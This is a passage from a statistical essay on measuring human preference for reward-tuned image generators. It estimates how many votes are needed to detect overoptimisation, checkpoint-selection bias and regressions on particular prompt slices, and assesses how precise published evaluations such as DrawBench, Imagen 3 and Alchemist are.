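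The lack of repeated prompts also undermines Lee's explanation of why curated questions make comparisons easier. Lee measured how much the win rate varied between prompts for the same pairs of chatbots, and the typical variance was 0.102 on Chatbot Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench. Chatbot Arena has one vote per prompt, so each prompt's win rate is 0% or 100%, and the variance includes all the noise from raters and individual answers. MT-Bench has several votes per question, and averaging them would lower the variance even if its questions differed just as much. The margins don't clearly support Lee's explanation either. When Lee drew equal numbers of votes from both sources, differences were easier to detect on MT-Bench, but its median margin over all pairs was 0.285, lower than the 0.321 on Chatbot Arena. A curated prompt suite may therefore not reduce the number of votes needed.

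These problems don't affect the formula, which is standard for independent votes. Lee also proposes a two-stage method for dividing votes between prompt types when a few types account for most of the difference.

### Finding the turning point in a tuning run

The best evidence from human votes that reward tuning first improves quality and then harms it comes from text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers tuned language models against a learned reward, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked people to compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. Light tuning improved the summaries. With stronger tuning, people liked them less than the reward predicted, and past some point, models with higher rewards wrote summaries that people liked less. Each result comes from a separate model with a different penalty, so the study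 doesn't show how quickly quality falls within a single training run.

For image generators, the curves mostly come from automatic scores. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large against their own reward model and saved a checkpoint every 60 steps, 18 in all. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash scored images for 2,048 prompts at each checkpoint. The proxy reward rose from −0.94 to 5.06 and was still rising after the GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Flash scores had peaked. By about step 1,020, the researchers could see rigid, frontal faces and invented details in the images. A comparison run with another reward, HPSv3, developed faults at a similar stage. That run's GPT-5 score averaged 7.18 over the 18 checkpoints, below the untuned model's 7.29, but Gemini-3-Flash scored it above the untuned model.

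The turning point varies a lot between runs, so a developer can't take a safe stopping point from another paper. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), images became severely over-saturated from around step 160 while the HPSv2 reward kept rising. When Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro against HPS, their automatic scores collapsed shortly after step 1,200.

A short literature search found no study that collected human votes on an image generator at more than two checkpoints of one tuning run, though one may exist. The GDRO study had two. Under the earlier assumption about odds, its quality votes imply that the Flow-GRPO checkpoint at step 400 would win about 31% of direct comparisons with the one at step 160. With only 20 sets of images and the variance components used here, this margin of −0.19 is just over two standard errors from zero. The untuned model won more quality votes than either checkpoint,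 so overall quality had probably peaked before step 160.

Near the peak, human preference changes slowly, which makes the turning point hard to find. In an invented run, the margin over the untuned model follows a smooth curve:

| Training step | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin over the untuned model | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0 |

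If the proxy reward rises throughout, the run is overoptimised from step 600 onwards. A comparison with the untuned model would not reveal this at step 1,000, because the tuned model still wins 55% of votes. The evaluator has to compare the tuned model with an earlier checkpoint. If margins add, the loss since step 600 is 0.01 at step 800, 0.04 at step 1,000 and 0.09 at step 1,200. Detecting these losses with 80% power takes about 19,600, 1,230 and 240 votes respectively in direct comparisons with the step-600 checkpoint.

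With 1,200 votes, the evaluator can therefore expect to detect the decline only from about step 1,000. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the peak, and the minimum detectable margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting the decline at half the distance takes sixteen times as many votes. Confirming that a late checkpoint is worse takes far fewer votes than finding the exact step at which quality began to fall.

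### Comparing checkpoints through a shared baseline

Evaluators often compare every checkpoint with the same baseline, such as the untuned model, and then compare the results. This wastes votes if the real question is whether one checkpoint is better than another. With n votes for each of two checkpoints against the baseline, the variance of the difference between their margins is

0.25/n + 0.25/n = 0.5/n,

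at a total cost of 2n votes. A direct comparison with only n/2 votes has the same variance, 0.25/(n/2). The shared baseline therefore takes four times as many votes in total. To detect a margin of 0.03 between two checkpoints with 80% power, the evaluator needs 2,180 direct votes or 8,720 votes against the baseline.

Medical researchers face the same problem when trials have compared two drugs with a placebo but not with each other. *Sample size and power considerations in network meta-analysis* gives the same ratio of four placebo trials to one direct trial. The ratio rises to 4.5 if one drug has twice as many trials as the other, and likewise for votes if an old checkpoint has twice as many against the baseline as the new one will receive. *Estimating the Power of Indirect Comparisons* lists the assumptions behind the factor of four, including equal variances for both comparisons and an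 equal number of trials in each.

The calculation also assumes that margins add, which is roughly true when all win rates are near one half. If both checkpoints are much better than the baseline, comparing them through it is even less efficient. Suppose they win 80% and 83% of votes against the baseline. In the Bradley–Terry model, the better one would win about 55% of direct comparisons, so the direct margin is 0.05, while the margins over the baseline differ by only 0.03. Using the shared baseline then takes almost seven times as many votes as comparing the checkpoints directly.

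Using the same prompts and baseline images for both checkpoints reduces the number of extra judgments needed. If the baseline image for one prompt is unusually good, it beats both checkpoints on that prompt, so its effect partly cancels when one checkpoint's result is subtracted from the other's. Rater noise does not cancel, because different people judge the two checkpoints.

With more checkpoints, the evaluator can spread votes evenly over every pair and fit one score per checkpoint. For six checkpoints, comparing each with the untuned model takes 2.4 times as many votes as comparing them with one another for the same precision. The ratio approaches two as the number of checkpoints grows. The evaluator still needs some comparisons with the untuned model to show whether tuning helped.

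### Choosing the best of many checkpoints

A developer who evaluates many checkpoints and reports the one with the highest win rate will usually overstate its quality, because that win rate is likely to be partly due to luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the untuned model, and each receives 400 independent votes against it. Each win rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the highest of the ten will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above 50%, or 53.8%. There is a 22% chance that at least one checkpoint would seem significantly better than the untuned model.

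The same thing can happen with automatic scores. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) measured the target reward every 10 steps on the full set of test prompts and used the curve to choose checkpoints. The final evaluation used prompts from the same set, with 64 images for each. Using many images per prompt averages out random variation between seeds, but the chosen checkpoint may still suit those prompts unusually well. The paper also reports results on DrawBench prompts, which it did not use to choose checkpoints.

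Developers can also see a peak where there is little evidence for one. *VideoScore2* (2025) describes a model that scores videos, not one that generates them. Its developers compared six checkpoints with human scores, concluded that performance peaked at around 300 steps, and used that checkpoint for their main results. But average accuracy was highest at 600 steps and correlation with the human scores was highest at 200. Only a looser measure of accuracy was highest at 300, by 0.05 percentage points. Accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 45.1%, and the published percentages are consistent with a test set of about 500 videos, for which a single accuracy has a standard error of about two points. The correlation fell from 0.62 at 200 steps to 0.57 at 700, which is better evidence of a late decline than of a peak at 300.

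The remedy is to choose the checkpoint with one set of votes and evaluate it with another, using new prompts, seeds and raters. Choosing with an automatic score also avoids bias in the human result, provided that people judge new images made from new prompts. If they judge the images that earned the high score, lucky seeds may raise both the automatic score and the human result.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* illustrates this separation well. Its author chose the settings for the untuned model using 87 development prompts, and fixed a single primary test, scored by automatic judges, before generating images for the 398 test prompts. The author decided on the first human check only after seeing the result of that test, but planned the second in advance and generated new images for it. The gap was 5.5 points in the first check and 6.5 in the second, so there was no sign of the shrinkage that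 tends to follow a lucky result. Both checks used the same prompts, however, so any luck in the choice of prompts would have affected both.

### Correcting for repeated looks

If a developer tests ten checkpoints for a loss, with separate votes and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% when nothing has changed. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, each result has to be 2.81 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96, and 80% power takes 3.33/δ² votes. For a margin δ of 0.05, that is about 1,330 votes per checkpoint instead of 785.

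If the run has already finished, the developer can use the full 5% significance level for each test by starting with the last checkpoint and working backwards, stopping at the first one without a significant loss. This works because the developer tests an earlier checkpoint only after finding a significant loss at every later one. The developer has to fix this order, and the checkpoint used for comparison, before seeing the votes.

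Repeated checks also raise the risk of a false alarm within a single comparison. If an evaluator checks the result after each fifth of the planned votes and stops as soon as it is significant at the 5% level, the overall risk is about 14%. The Pocock rule corrects this by requiring a difference of 2.41 standard errors at every check, which raises the maximum number of votes by about 23% for the same 80% power. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires 4.56 standard errors at the first check, falling to 2.04 at the last, and raises the maximum by only about 3%, or from 2,180 votes to about 2,240 for a margin of 0.03.

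The O'Brien–Fleming rule suits a developer who expects a small change but wants to stop early if the images have become much worse. Stopping early still exaggerates the difference, because the study is most likely to stop when chance has made it look large. A developer who needs to know how much worse the images are should collect more votes after stopping and estimate the loss from those alone.

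## How many judgments it takes to detect a regression on some prompts

If tuning has made the images for one kind of prompt so much worse that people prefer the old model's images three times out of four, an evaluator who knows which prompts to check needs only about 31 votes to detect the loss. Without knowing that, the evaluator may be unable to detect it however many votes they collect.

### Why one vote per prompt cannot reveal a hidden slice

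In the running example, the damaged generator wins 54% of votes on 95% of prompts and 25% on the other 5%, while the uniform generator wins 52.55% on every prompt. No test can tell the two generators apart if the evaluator draws prompts at random, ignores their content and collects one vote per prompt.

To prove this, let p be the tuned model's win rate on a randomly drawn prompt, averaged over seeds and raters. A single vote on that prompt favours the tuned model with probability E[p], the average of p over all prompts, which is 0.5255 for both generators. With a new prompt, seed and rater for every vote, the votes are independent. Any particular sequence of n votes with k wins therefore has probability

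0.5255^k × 0.4745^(n−k)

for both generators. A statistical test is a rule that turns such a sequence into a verdict, so it reports damage equally often for both. If its false-alarm rate on the uniform generator is 5%, its power to detect the damaged one is also 5%, whether n is 200 or a million.

Lee appears to reach the opposite conclusion, but the proof uses a likelihood ratio that contains each prompt's own margin, so it applies only to an evaluator who already knows those margins. In Lee's model, margins vary at random between prompts, and the number of votes needed to detect a difference depends on the average squared margin. Suppose the tuned model wins 70% of votes on half the prompts and 30% on the other half. The average squared margin is 0.04, so by Lee's result an evaluator with enough votes should almost certainly find a difference. But if an evaluator who doesn't know the margins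 collects one vote on each randomly drawn prompt, every vote is a fair coin toss, just as if the models were equal.

The impossibility result applies only when the evaluator uses the votes alone. The practical solution is to read the prompts and sort them into groups. The evaluator could also collect more votes on each prompt.

### What repeat votes add

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, use coins to explain the value of repetition. If you flip each of many coins twice, and heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each come up about a quarter of the time, almost all the coins must be nearly fair. A mixture of coins biased towards heads and towards tails would produce more matching pairs.

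The same is true of prompts if each vote uses a new seed and a different rater. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 prompts with two votes each.

| Votes on the prompt | Uniform generator | Damaged generator |
|---|---|---|
| Both for the tuned model | 276 | 280 |
| One for each model | 499 | 491 |
| Both for the old model | 225 | 229 |

Detecting this tiny difference with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm takes about 24,000 prompts with two votes each, or 48,000 votes. With ten votes per prompt, about 600 prompts are enough, or 6,000 votes in all, because ten votes provide 45 pairs to compare. For the average margin, by contrast, every vote should go to a new prompt.

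Kania, Wasserman and Balakrishnan (2025) show in *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data* that, with few votes per prompt and many prompts, the smallest detectable spread in win rates is proportional to 1/(√t × n^(1/4)), where t is the number of votes per prompt and n is the number of prompts. Halving the smallest detectable spread therefore takes four times as many votes per prompt or sixteen times as many prompts.

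Even a successful test of this kind shows only that the win rate varies between prompts, which can happen without any regression. Consider a third generator that matches the old model on 86% of prompts and wins 68.2% of votes on the other 14%. Its average win rate is 52.55%, and its prompt variance is 0.004, the same as the damaged generator's. With two votes per prompt, its data can't be distinguished from the damaged generator's.

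This follows from the formula for the probability of k wins in t votes on a random prompt, which is

(t choose k) × E[p^k × (1 − p)^(t−k)].

Multiplying out the brackets leaves only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^t. With two votes per prompt, an evaluator can therefore estimate only the average and variance of the win rates. A third vote would distinguish a few prompts with large losses from a few with large gains. But even an evaluator who knew that the generator was either the damaged one or the harmless one would need about 40,000 prompts with three votes each to tell which.

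More prompts do not fully make up for having few votes on each. Tian and colleagues measure the error in an estimated distribution of win rates by how far, on average, the win rates would have to shift to match the true ones. They prove that with t votes per prompt, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), however many prompts there are. The uniform and damaged generators are only 0.028 apart on this measure, so a method that could estimate every distribution to within that distance would need at least ten votes per prompt. Kania and colleagues show that two votes per prompt are in principle enough to test whether all prompts have the same win rate. To test for a more complicated pattern, a fixed number of votes per prompt may not be enough, even with unlimited prompts.

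### Slices named in advance

An evaluator needs far fewer votes if they can say beforehand which prompts may have regressed. On a slice with a win rate of 25%, the margin is −0.25, and the usual formula gives 1.96/0.25², or about 31 independent votes for 80% power. An exact binomial test first reaches 80% power with 30 votes.

The evaluator can write or select 31 prompts that belong to the slice. If the slice makes up 5% of a random suite, the suite needs about 630 prompts to include that many. A random suite of 200 contains about ten. With one vote on each of the ten, the result is significant at the 5% level only if the tuned model wins at most one vote or at least nine. At a true win rate of 25%, it wins at most one vote in 24% of studies. The table also includes slices with smaller losses.

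| Win rate on the slice | Votes on the slice for 80% power | Random prompts needed if the slice is 5% of them | Power with ten votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31 | 630 | 24% |
| 35% | 87 | 1,700 | 9% |
| 40% | 196 | 3,900 | 5% |
| 45% | 785 | 15,700 | 2% |

Some existing benchmarks already group prompts by skill. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts from graphic designers who use text-to-visual tools in their work. The prompts cover objects, scenes, attributes, relations, comparison, differentiation, logic and counting. Even if each prompt counted towards only one of these eight skills, each skill would have 200 prompts on average, enough to detect a 40% win rate on that skill with one vote per prompt.

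But a general list of skills may not include the ones a particular reward has damaged. When Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro against HPS, automatic scores for aesthetics rose while scores for composition and consistency with the prompt fell. Tuning against an object detector had roughly the opposite effect. A developer who uses a preference reward should include prompts with several objects in specified positions, and one who uses a detector should include prompts where style and lighting matter.

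A slice can also consist of prompts that leave out a particular detail. *DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often faster versions of image generators, which had not been tuned on a reward, changed an object's colour when the prompt didn't specify one. Naming a colour in the prompt reduced the change by 74% to 90%, so a suite in which every prompt specifies the colour would have missed most of it. Similarly, a drift towards anime should be easiest to see in prompts that don't mention a style.

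### Errors in the slice labels

Evaluators with thousands of prompts may use a language model to sort them into slices. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* used one to classify prompts by whether they call for strict adherence or leave the generator some freedom. Two of the developers labelled 400 prompts by hand, and their strict-or-not labels matched the model's on 89.5%.

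A classifier with around 90% accuracy is good enough for a common category, but for a rare one it can greatly increase the number of votes a test needs. Suppose it correctly recognises 90% of the prompts in the damaged 5% slice and wrongly adds 10% of all other prompts. Of every 1,000 prompts, it selects 45 from the slice and 95 from outside it. The damaged generator's win rate on this mixture is about 44.7%, and detecting a loss that small takes about 690 votes instead of 31. A person should therefore check the prompts the classifier selects, which is much less work than collecting hundreds of extra votes.

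### Clustering within a slice

The 31 votes are enough only if they are independent. With the variance components from the earlier examples (0.05 for prompts, 0.08 for seeds and 0.12 for raters), an evaluator who reuses prompts needs more votes but fewer prompts.

| Votes on each slice prompt | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 31 | 31 |
| Four image pairs, one rating each | 50 | 13 |
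| One image pair, three ratings | 64 | 21 |
| Four image pairs, three ratings each | 120 | 10 |

A 200-prompt suite with twelve votes per prompt would contain about ten prompts from a 5% slice, about as many as the last row requires. But ten prompts give a poor estimate of how much prompts vary, and allowing for this with a t-test lowers power from 80% to about 70%. Spreading the same 2,400 votes over 2,400 random prompts would put about 120 prompts in the slice, enough to make detection almost certain.

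Some studies account for clustering by resampling. *Panoptic Scene Program Diffusion Transformer* (2026), which used 200 prompts and three votes per image pair, reports confidence intervals from 10,000 artificial samples, each made by drawing whole prompts at random with their votes attached. This works well for a whole suite, but on a slice of ten prompts the usual intervals from this method are too narrow. Those meant to contain the true margin 95% of the time would do so only about 90% of the time.

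Similar prompts can give correlated results. Yin and colleagues combined 48 objects with four sentence templates. The colour changes had a correlation of 0.18 between prompts about the same object, but only 0.03 between prompts with the same template. If votes follow a similar pattern, prompts that test counting should cover many different objects instead of asking for three apples, four apples and five apples.

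A small panel also adds error here. If three people share the 31 votes and their overall leanings have the variance of 0.01 assumed earlier, power falls from 80% to about 66%. Raters' leanings may be stronger than this on a single slice. For example, a rater who dislikes anime may vote the same way on every prompt in an illustration slice.

### Testing twenty slices at once

Developers usually want to check more than one slice. If tuning has changed nothing and they test 20 separate slices at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm and a 40% chance that at least one slice seems worse.

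Under the same correction as for repeated tests of checkpoints, known as the Bonferroni correction, each slice has to pass a level of 0.25%, which means a result at least 3.02 standard errors from zero. For a slice with a win rate of 25%, 80% power now takes

(3.02 + 0.84)² / (4 × 0.25²) ≈ 60

votes, or 1,200 for all 20 slices. With four image pairs per prompt and three ratings per pair, clustering raises this to about 230 votes per slice and 4,600 in all.

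The number of votes needed per slice grows slowly as slices are added. With 100 slices, each needs about 75 votes, although the total rises to 7,500. One prompt can count towards several slices, such as counting and rendered text, which reduces the total. The Bonferroni correction remains valid when slices overlap. Holm's method gives at least as much power with the same protection against false alarms. With 20 slices, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

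If the 20 slices each make up 5% of prompts and don't overlap, a random suite of 1,200 will contain about 60 prompts from each, so there is no need to select prompts specially. If each slice makes up only 1%, a random suite would need about 6,000 prompts to contain 60 from each.

The correction makes small suites much less likely to detect a regression. With ten votes per slice, a loss passes the corrected threshold only if the tuned model loses all ten. If the tuned model's true win rate on a slice is 25%, that happens in 6% of studies.

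### Failures the suite never samples

A random set of prompts may include none of the type on which the model got worse. If tuning has made the model worse on a type that makes up 1% of prompts, 200 random prompts have a 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of including none of that type. With 299 prompts, the chance of including at least one is 95%. If the type is missing, adding seeds or raters can't reveal the regression.

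Including one such prompt is also far from enough to detect the problem, because in a preference study it adds a single vote for the old model to dozens of other votes. An evaluator who knows the prompt type in advance but relies on random prompts to supply it needs about 3,100 prompts to collect 31 votes on that type.

A different calculation applies if people can recognise the failure on sight, such as a hand with six fingers. Suppose raters check one image for each of 200 random prompts and find no such hands. The highest failure rate f that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies

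(1 − f)²⁰⁰ = 0.05,

so f is about 1.5%. For larger samples, 3/n is a good approximation. If raters notice only half the bad hands, the data allow a true rate of about 3%.

Some faults appear with only a small share of the seeds for a prompt. If a type of prompt makes up 1% of all prompts and one in ten of its images is faulty, only one image in 1,000 overall has the fault. An evaluator who makes one image for each of 200 random prompts then has an 82% chance of seeing no faulty images. Extra seeds do help in this case, but only on prompts where the fault can occur.

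The old model may also have drawn some bad hands. If it did so in 1% of images and the tuned model does so in 3%, the developer needs about 770 images from each model, on different prompts, to detect the increase with 80% power.

These probabilities assume that the evaluation prompts are a random sample of the prompts users will write. If whoever wrote a suite by hand didn't think of reflections in mirrors, the suite will have no prompts about them, no matter how often the evaluator uses it.

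### When a slice shows no significant loss

As with a whole suite, a non-significant result on a slice does not show that the slice is unharmed. If the tuned model wins five of ten votes, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 19% to 81%, so a loss as large as the one in the running example remains possible. An evaluator who tests 20 slices with ten votes each and finds nothing significant should report that the study could not detect even severe losses on any slice.

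To show that it is, the evaluator again has to rule out any loss above a chosen limit, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. If the limit is 0.05 and the models are truly equal on the slice, 80% power takes

(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 620

votes. The 1.645 gives a 5% risk of passing a slice whose loss is exactly at the limit. The stricter check in the previous section, which required the whole 95% interval to lie above the limit, would take 785.

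| Largest acceptable loss | Lowest acceptable win rate | Votes per slice if the models are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45% | 620 |
| 0.10 | 40% | 155 |
| 0.15 | 35% | 69 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25 |

Checking 20 separate slices at a limit of 0.05 would take about 12,400 votes, but a developer who wants all 20 to pass before release needs more. If each slice has an 80% chance of passing, all 20 pass only 1% of the time. For an 80% chance that all 20 pass when nothing is wrong, each slice needs about 1,550 votes, or 31,000 in total. The developer doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because a damaged generator would be released only if its damaged slice passed by mistake, and the risk of that is already at most 5%.

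Widening the limit to 0.10 reduces the total for the 20 slices to about 7,700 votes. Many developers would accept that limit on a minor slice but not on one that matters to most of their users. They can set a different limit for each slice, provided they do so before seeing the votes.

### Slices found after seeing the votes

Evaluators often look through the prompts that a tuned model lost and notice that several share a feature. This is a sensible way to find problems, but testing for that pattern on the same votes can be very misleading.

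Suppose a generator has a true win rate of 52.55% on each of 20 slices, and an evaluator collects ten votes per slice. The worst slice will have only 2.4 wins out of ten on average, so it will look like a slice with a true win rate of 25%, although tuning has not damaged it. A Bonferroni correction can account for 20 slices named in advance, but not for a slice the evaluator defined after reading the results, because nobody knows how many other groupings would have attracted attention.

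Checking the suspicious slice again is a good idea, but the result depends on what the evaluator reuses. If prompts, seeds and raters vary within each slice as in the earlier examples, the expected win rates in the second check are:

| Second check of the worst slice | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| Same images, new raters | 38% |
| Same prompts, new seeds and raters | 47% |
| New prompts, seeds and raters | 53% |

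Rating the same images again keeps the unlucky seeds, so enough new ratings would make a regression that doesn't exist look highly significant. Even with new seeds, the same prompts still do a little worse than average, because the evaluator picked them partly for being unfavourable to the tuned model. Only new prompts give an unbiased estimate for the slice.

The evaluator therefore needs to write down a rule for the slice, such as "the prompt asks for a person holding an object", and find new prompts that fit it. Ideally, someone who hasn't seen the votes applies the rule. An evaluator who tests only one slice this way doesn't need to correct for the many groupings considered earlier. But the win rate that drew attention to the slice probably exaggerates the loss, so the second study should be large enough to detect a smaller one. Detecting a win rate of 40% takes 196 votes, compared with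 31 for a win rate of 25%.

Splitting existing data in half is an alternative, and Yin and colleagues tested a version of it. They compared how often two generators produced each of 11 colours. Adding up the sizes of the differences gives a positive total even if the generators are identical, because the counts differ by chance. In simulations with no true change and 64 images per model for each prompt, a test on this total gave a false alarm 98% of the time. Subtracting an estimate of the part due to chance reduced this to 56%.

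The solution was to use half of the images to identify which colours had become more or less common, measure the change in those directions on the other half, then swap the halves and average the results. The false alarm rate fell to 5.2%. Power was 75% with 32 images and 92% with 64. But both halves contained the same prompts with different seeds, so the split alone does not show that a change would occur on other prompts. For human votes, the evaluator should put all the votes on any given prompt into the same half.

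Splitting also leaves few votes for confirmation. In a 200-prompt suite, half of a 5% slice is five prompts. It is usually better to explore with all the existing votes and then collect new ones on the suspected slice alone.

### Published results by category

A short search found no human evaluation that compared a reward-tuned image generator with its untuned original on enough prompts in each category to detect a modest regression there, although one may exist. Several studies do divide their prompts into categories.

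The user study in *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) compared a tuned version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the original. It had 18 participants and 60 prompts, 15 each for anime, concept art, paintings and photos. The researchers counted each prompt as a win, a tie or a loss by majority vote. Each category therefore provides at most 15 results, and without ties, one model has to win at least 12 for the difference to be significant. If the tuned model's true win rate in a category were only 25%, a study of this size would detect the regression 46% of the time.

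*SIPO* (2025) describes a study with 200 prompts in five groups, including people, animals, and food and everyday items. If the prompts were split evenly, each group would have 40, and one vote per prompt would be enough to detect a win rate of about 28%. One group contrasts scenes containing one object with scenes containing several, so it probably overlaps with the others.

The choice of images can also hide a regression on some prompts. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) sorted each method's samples by PickScore and used the image with the middle score in its survey. This avoids judging a model by its best image, but it also excludes its worst ones. If a fault lowers PickScore and affects one image in four, raters will rarely see it.

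Some results suggest uneven gains without showing a regression. The tuned model in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) did best on paintings and concept art, according to automatic scores. For *OneReward* (2025), 40 people rated a reward-tuned model that fills in missing parts of images. They judged 69% of its results usable, compared with 52% for the next best model. It also led on most other measures, but Ideogram, a competing product, scored slightly higher for consistency of style. That comparison doesn't show whether tuning made the model's style less consistent.

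*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes the clearest case of a known fault that affects only some prompts. Tuning pushed images towards photorealism even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. To counter this, the developers added an automatic check that runs only on prompts where photorealism would be a fault. It compares each image with one from the untuned model and removes any positive preference reward if the new image has become too photographic.

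Their tuned version of FLUX.2-dev later scored 69 points above the original on the Arena leaderboard, where users vote on pairs of images without knowing which models made them. On the usual Elo scale, this implies a win rate of about 60%. That is a substantial overall gain, but the tuned model could still be worse on cartoons. If cartoons made up 5% of prompts and it won only 25% of votes on them, it would reach the same overall win rate by winning just under 62% of votes on the other prompts.

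To check for this fault, an evaluator could show human raters cartoon prompts with an image from each model and ask which image looks more like a photograph. If raters picked the tuned model's image 80% of the time, about 22 independent votes would be enough to detect the drift. Finding out whether people like the cartoons less would still require preference votes, and probably many more of them.

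## What evaluations of the size now published can detect

The larger evaluations described here can detect an average margin of about 0.05, which corresponds to a win rate of 55%. Several human studies of reward-tuned generators can detect only margins above 0.1. These figures assume the variance components from the earlier examples of 0.05 for prompts, 0.08 for seeds and 0.12 for raters, of which 0.01 comes from raters' overall leanings. The true components differ between studies, so the figures are better for comparing designs than for judging any single result.

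### Evaluations up to 2022

Of the 20 papers with human evaluations in the survey by Otani and colleagues, 18 reported the number of samples judged, 11 reported the number of raters, and only four reported the number of ratings per sample. A reader needs all three numbers to estimate the error of a result, and at most four of the papers reported all three.

Many of the surveyed papers used fewer than 100 samples per model. With 100 prompts, one image pair per prompt and one vote per pair, the minimum detectable margin is 0.14. Unlimited votes on the same 100 pairs would lower it only to 0.10.

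Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) introduced DrawBench along with Google's first Imagen model in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*. They chose about 200 prompts in 11 categories so that the suite would be large enough to test a model well but small enough for people to judge. Each model made eight images per prompt. Raters compared two models' sets side by side, once for image quality and once for match with the prompt, and each time picked the better set or said they were indifferent. Twenty-five people judged each category, 275 in all.

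If each rater judged every prompt in their category, each question received about 5,000 votes. Counting the eight images as eight seeds gives a minimum detectable margin of about 0.05. This is close to 0.044, the smallest margin that 200 prompts can detect with any number of seeds and raters. The 0.05 figure is a rough estimate, because people may judge a set by its best or worst image.

The same paper reports an interval that seems to leave out the variation between prompts. For 200 captions from COCO, raters said whether an Imagen picture or the original photograph looked more real. After the researchers removed inattentive raters, each image had 73 ratings. Raters preferred Imagen's picture 39.5% of the time, with a stated error of ±0.75 points. Treating all 14,600 ratings as independent would give a 95% interval of ±0.8 points. With the illustrative components and one image per caption,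 the interval for captions in general would be about ±5 points.

Saharia and colleagues report that Imagen did significantly better on captions without people, where raters preferred it 43.9% of the time. The stated errors suggest that about 110 of the 200 captions had no people, which implies a preference rate of about 34% on the other 90 or so. The ten-point gap is only about two standard errors when prompts and seeds are counted as sources of error. Even a subset with almost half of a 200-prompt suite may therefore be too small to establish a ten-point difference reliably.

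### Imagen 3: the same number of ratings on three suites

Google's later report *Imagen 3* (2024) describes a much larger evaluation, in which raters compared six models in every possible pairing. Each pair received 2,500 ratings per question and prompt suite, which the developers considered a good compromise between cost and reliability. They spread the ratings evenly over the prompts, hid the models' names and randomised which model's image appeared on which side for every rating. For overall preference, they used GenAI-Bench, DrawBench and the 170-prompt DALL·E 3 Eval.

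The precision depends on whether each rating concerned a new pair of images. Each rater gave about 2% of the ratings in a comparison, so each comparison had about 50 raters. The first two columns of margins assume that every rating came from a different person, while the last two allow for the raters' overall leanings.

| Suite | Prompts | New pair for every rating | One pair per prompt | New pairs, 50 raters | One pair, 50 raters |
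|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 1,600 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| DrawBench | 200 | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.064 | 0.084 |
| DALL·E 3 Eval | 170 | 0.054 | 0.080 | 0.067 | 0.089 |

The report doesn't give the number of images each model made per prompt for the human evaluation, so either case is possible. For DALL·E 3 on the two smaller suites, the evaluation used images that DALL·E 3's developers had already released, so a new image for each of the 12 to 15 ratings per prompt seems unlikely.

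On GenAI-Bench, the grouping of ratings by prompt hardly affects the minimum detectable margin, because each prompt received only one or two ratings. The number of raters matters more. If the 2,500 ratings had come from 2,500 people, the margin would have been about 0.03 instead of 0.05. Google recruited 3,225 raters for the whole project, but each comparison used only a small share of them.

Close scores on the small suites are weak evidence that people like the models equally. On DALL·E 3 Eval, for example, the four leading models had close scores for overall preference, but a comparison there would probably miss a true win rate of 55%. The report's clearest result came from a comparison on 1,000 long, detailed prompts, where raters judged that Imagen 3's image matched a reference photograph better than the second-best model's 63% of the time. That is well above the win rate of about 55%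 that a comparison of this size could detect.

In December 2024, the developers repeated the evaluation with an updated Imagen 3 and five more external models. They reported results only on GenAI-Bench, the largest of the three suites. They also compared each model only with the four ranked just above it and the four just below, rather than with every other model as before, which puts more of the votes into close comparisons.

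### Alchemist: three assessors and a majority vote

Startsev, Ustyuzhanin and colleagues (2025), in *Alchemist*, tuned five versions of Stable Diffusion on a small set of carefully chosen images. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, so there was no proxy reward. The evaluation is still relevant because it measured several kinds of quality separately and showed a loss on one of them.

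For each of 500 test prompts, three trained assessors compared an image from the tuned model with one from the original. They judged match with the prompt, aesthetic quality, complexity and fidelity, here meaning freedom from defects. The majority answer decided the result for each prompt, and a two-sided binomial test compared the win rate with 50%. Because each prompt counts once, the test includes the variation between prompts and seeds, which a test on all 1,500 votes would have understated.

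Without ties, an evaluation with 500 results can detect a margin of 0.063. This is a margin between majority answers, which may be larger or smaller than the margin between individual votes. The calculation also assumes that many people shared the work. If the same three people judged everything, their leanings would raise the minimum detectable margin for individual votes to about 0.17.

| Tuned model against its original | Match with prompt | Aesthetics | Complexity | Fidelity |
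|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 53% | 64% | 78% | 47% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 57% | 69% | 81% | 56% |
| SDXL | 52% | 61% | 78% | 51% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 51% | 57% | 67% | 50% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 49% | 62% | 72% | 41% |

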